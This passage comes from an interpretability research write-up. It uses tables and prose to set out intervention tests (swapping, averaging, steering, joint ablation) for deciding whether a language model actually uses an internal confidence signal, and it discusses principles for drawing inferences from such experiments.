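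| Bystander | *ρ* near 0 | No change | No loss | No loss | No specific change |
| Redundant signal | *ρ* between 0 and 1 | Confidence partly follows | Little loss | Clear loss | Confidence shifts |
| Permissive component | *ρ* near 0 | No change | No loss | No loss | Many outputs fail |
| Abnormal route | Any value | Confidence may follow | No loss | No loss | Confidence shifts |

An abnormal route can make a signal look used in every test that sets the signal to a new value. It can't explain a loss when the researcher averages the signal, because natural variation along that route never affected the output. Holding later neurons within their natural ranges provides a second check, though it can miss unnatural combinations of their values.

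The next table gives the most direct test for each pair and whether anyone has run it on confidence. "Swap" and "average" mean swapping or averaging the signal.

| Pair | Test that separates them | Run on confidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Used signal and bystander | Swap | Yes, with whole states |
| Used signal and redundant signal | Steer by a natural amount; average at one position | Averaging only |
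| Used signal and permissive component | Swap | Yes, with whole states |
| Used signal and abnormal route | Average at one position | Yes, with whole states |
| Bystander and redundant signal | Average at every position | Error detection only, at two positions |
| Bystander and permissive component | Push far outside the range | Not systematically |
| Bystander and abnormal route | Push far outside the range | Partly, through steering |
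| Redundant signal and permissive component | Average at every position | Error detection only, at two positions |
| Redundant signal and abnormal route | Average at every position | Error detection only, at two positions |
| Permissive component and abnormal route | Push far up and far down | Partly, through steering |

Nearly all the positive entries come from experiments by Kumaran and colleagues. The main experiments still missing are steering by an amount measured to occur naturally and joint ablation of stated confidence. Both can be done with only the published weights and no new training.

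The hypotheses can also be true together. A signal might be used at one position and redundant at another, or it might carry information about each answer while keeping later layers in their working range. The researcher should therefore expect intermediate results, and reporting the size of each effect will be more useful than reporting pass or fail.

### Checking the inferences

Hu and colleagues set out principles for inferring a mechanism from an intervention's result, based on mistakes that both neuroscientists and interpretability researchers have made. These principles are a useful check on a protocol like this. Two of them are to distinguish information that a system represents from information it uses, and to distinguish whether a component matters from what it does. The swaps and the equivalence test address whether the model uses the signal. The reversed scale addresses what the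 signal does, since it tests a prediction that follows from the signal's supposed meaning.

The protocol assumes that confidence lies along one straight direction, which could be wrong. If swapping the whole state changes the confidence ratings but swapping only the part along that direction does not, the researcher should look for several directions, or a curved set of states, before concluding that the signal is unused.

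Hu and colleagues also ask how the parts of a mechanism depend on each other. Joint ablation can show that each of two positions can compensate for the loss of the other, but it can't show whether both get the signal from a third place or one gets it from the other. A researcher could test this by steering the last answer token and measuring the signal at the newline, with attention between the two positions intact and with it blocked. The reverse experiment would be pointless because the newline comes after the answer token and cannot affect it.

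Their remaining principles concern how much a conclusion depends on the method of measurement and on the particular model. To test dependence on the method, the researcher would find *d* in a second way, such as with a probe trained on correctness. To test dependence on the model, the researcher would repeat the whole protocol in another one. The same direction won't exist there, and the newline may not matter, so the researcher would compare the pattern of results across the five tests.
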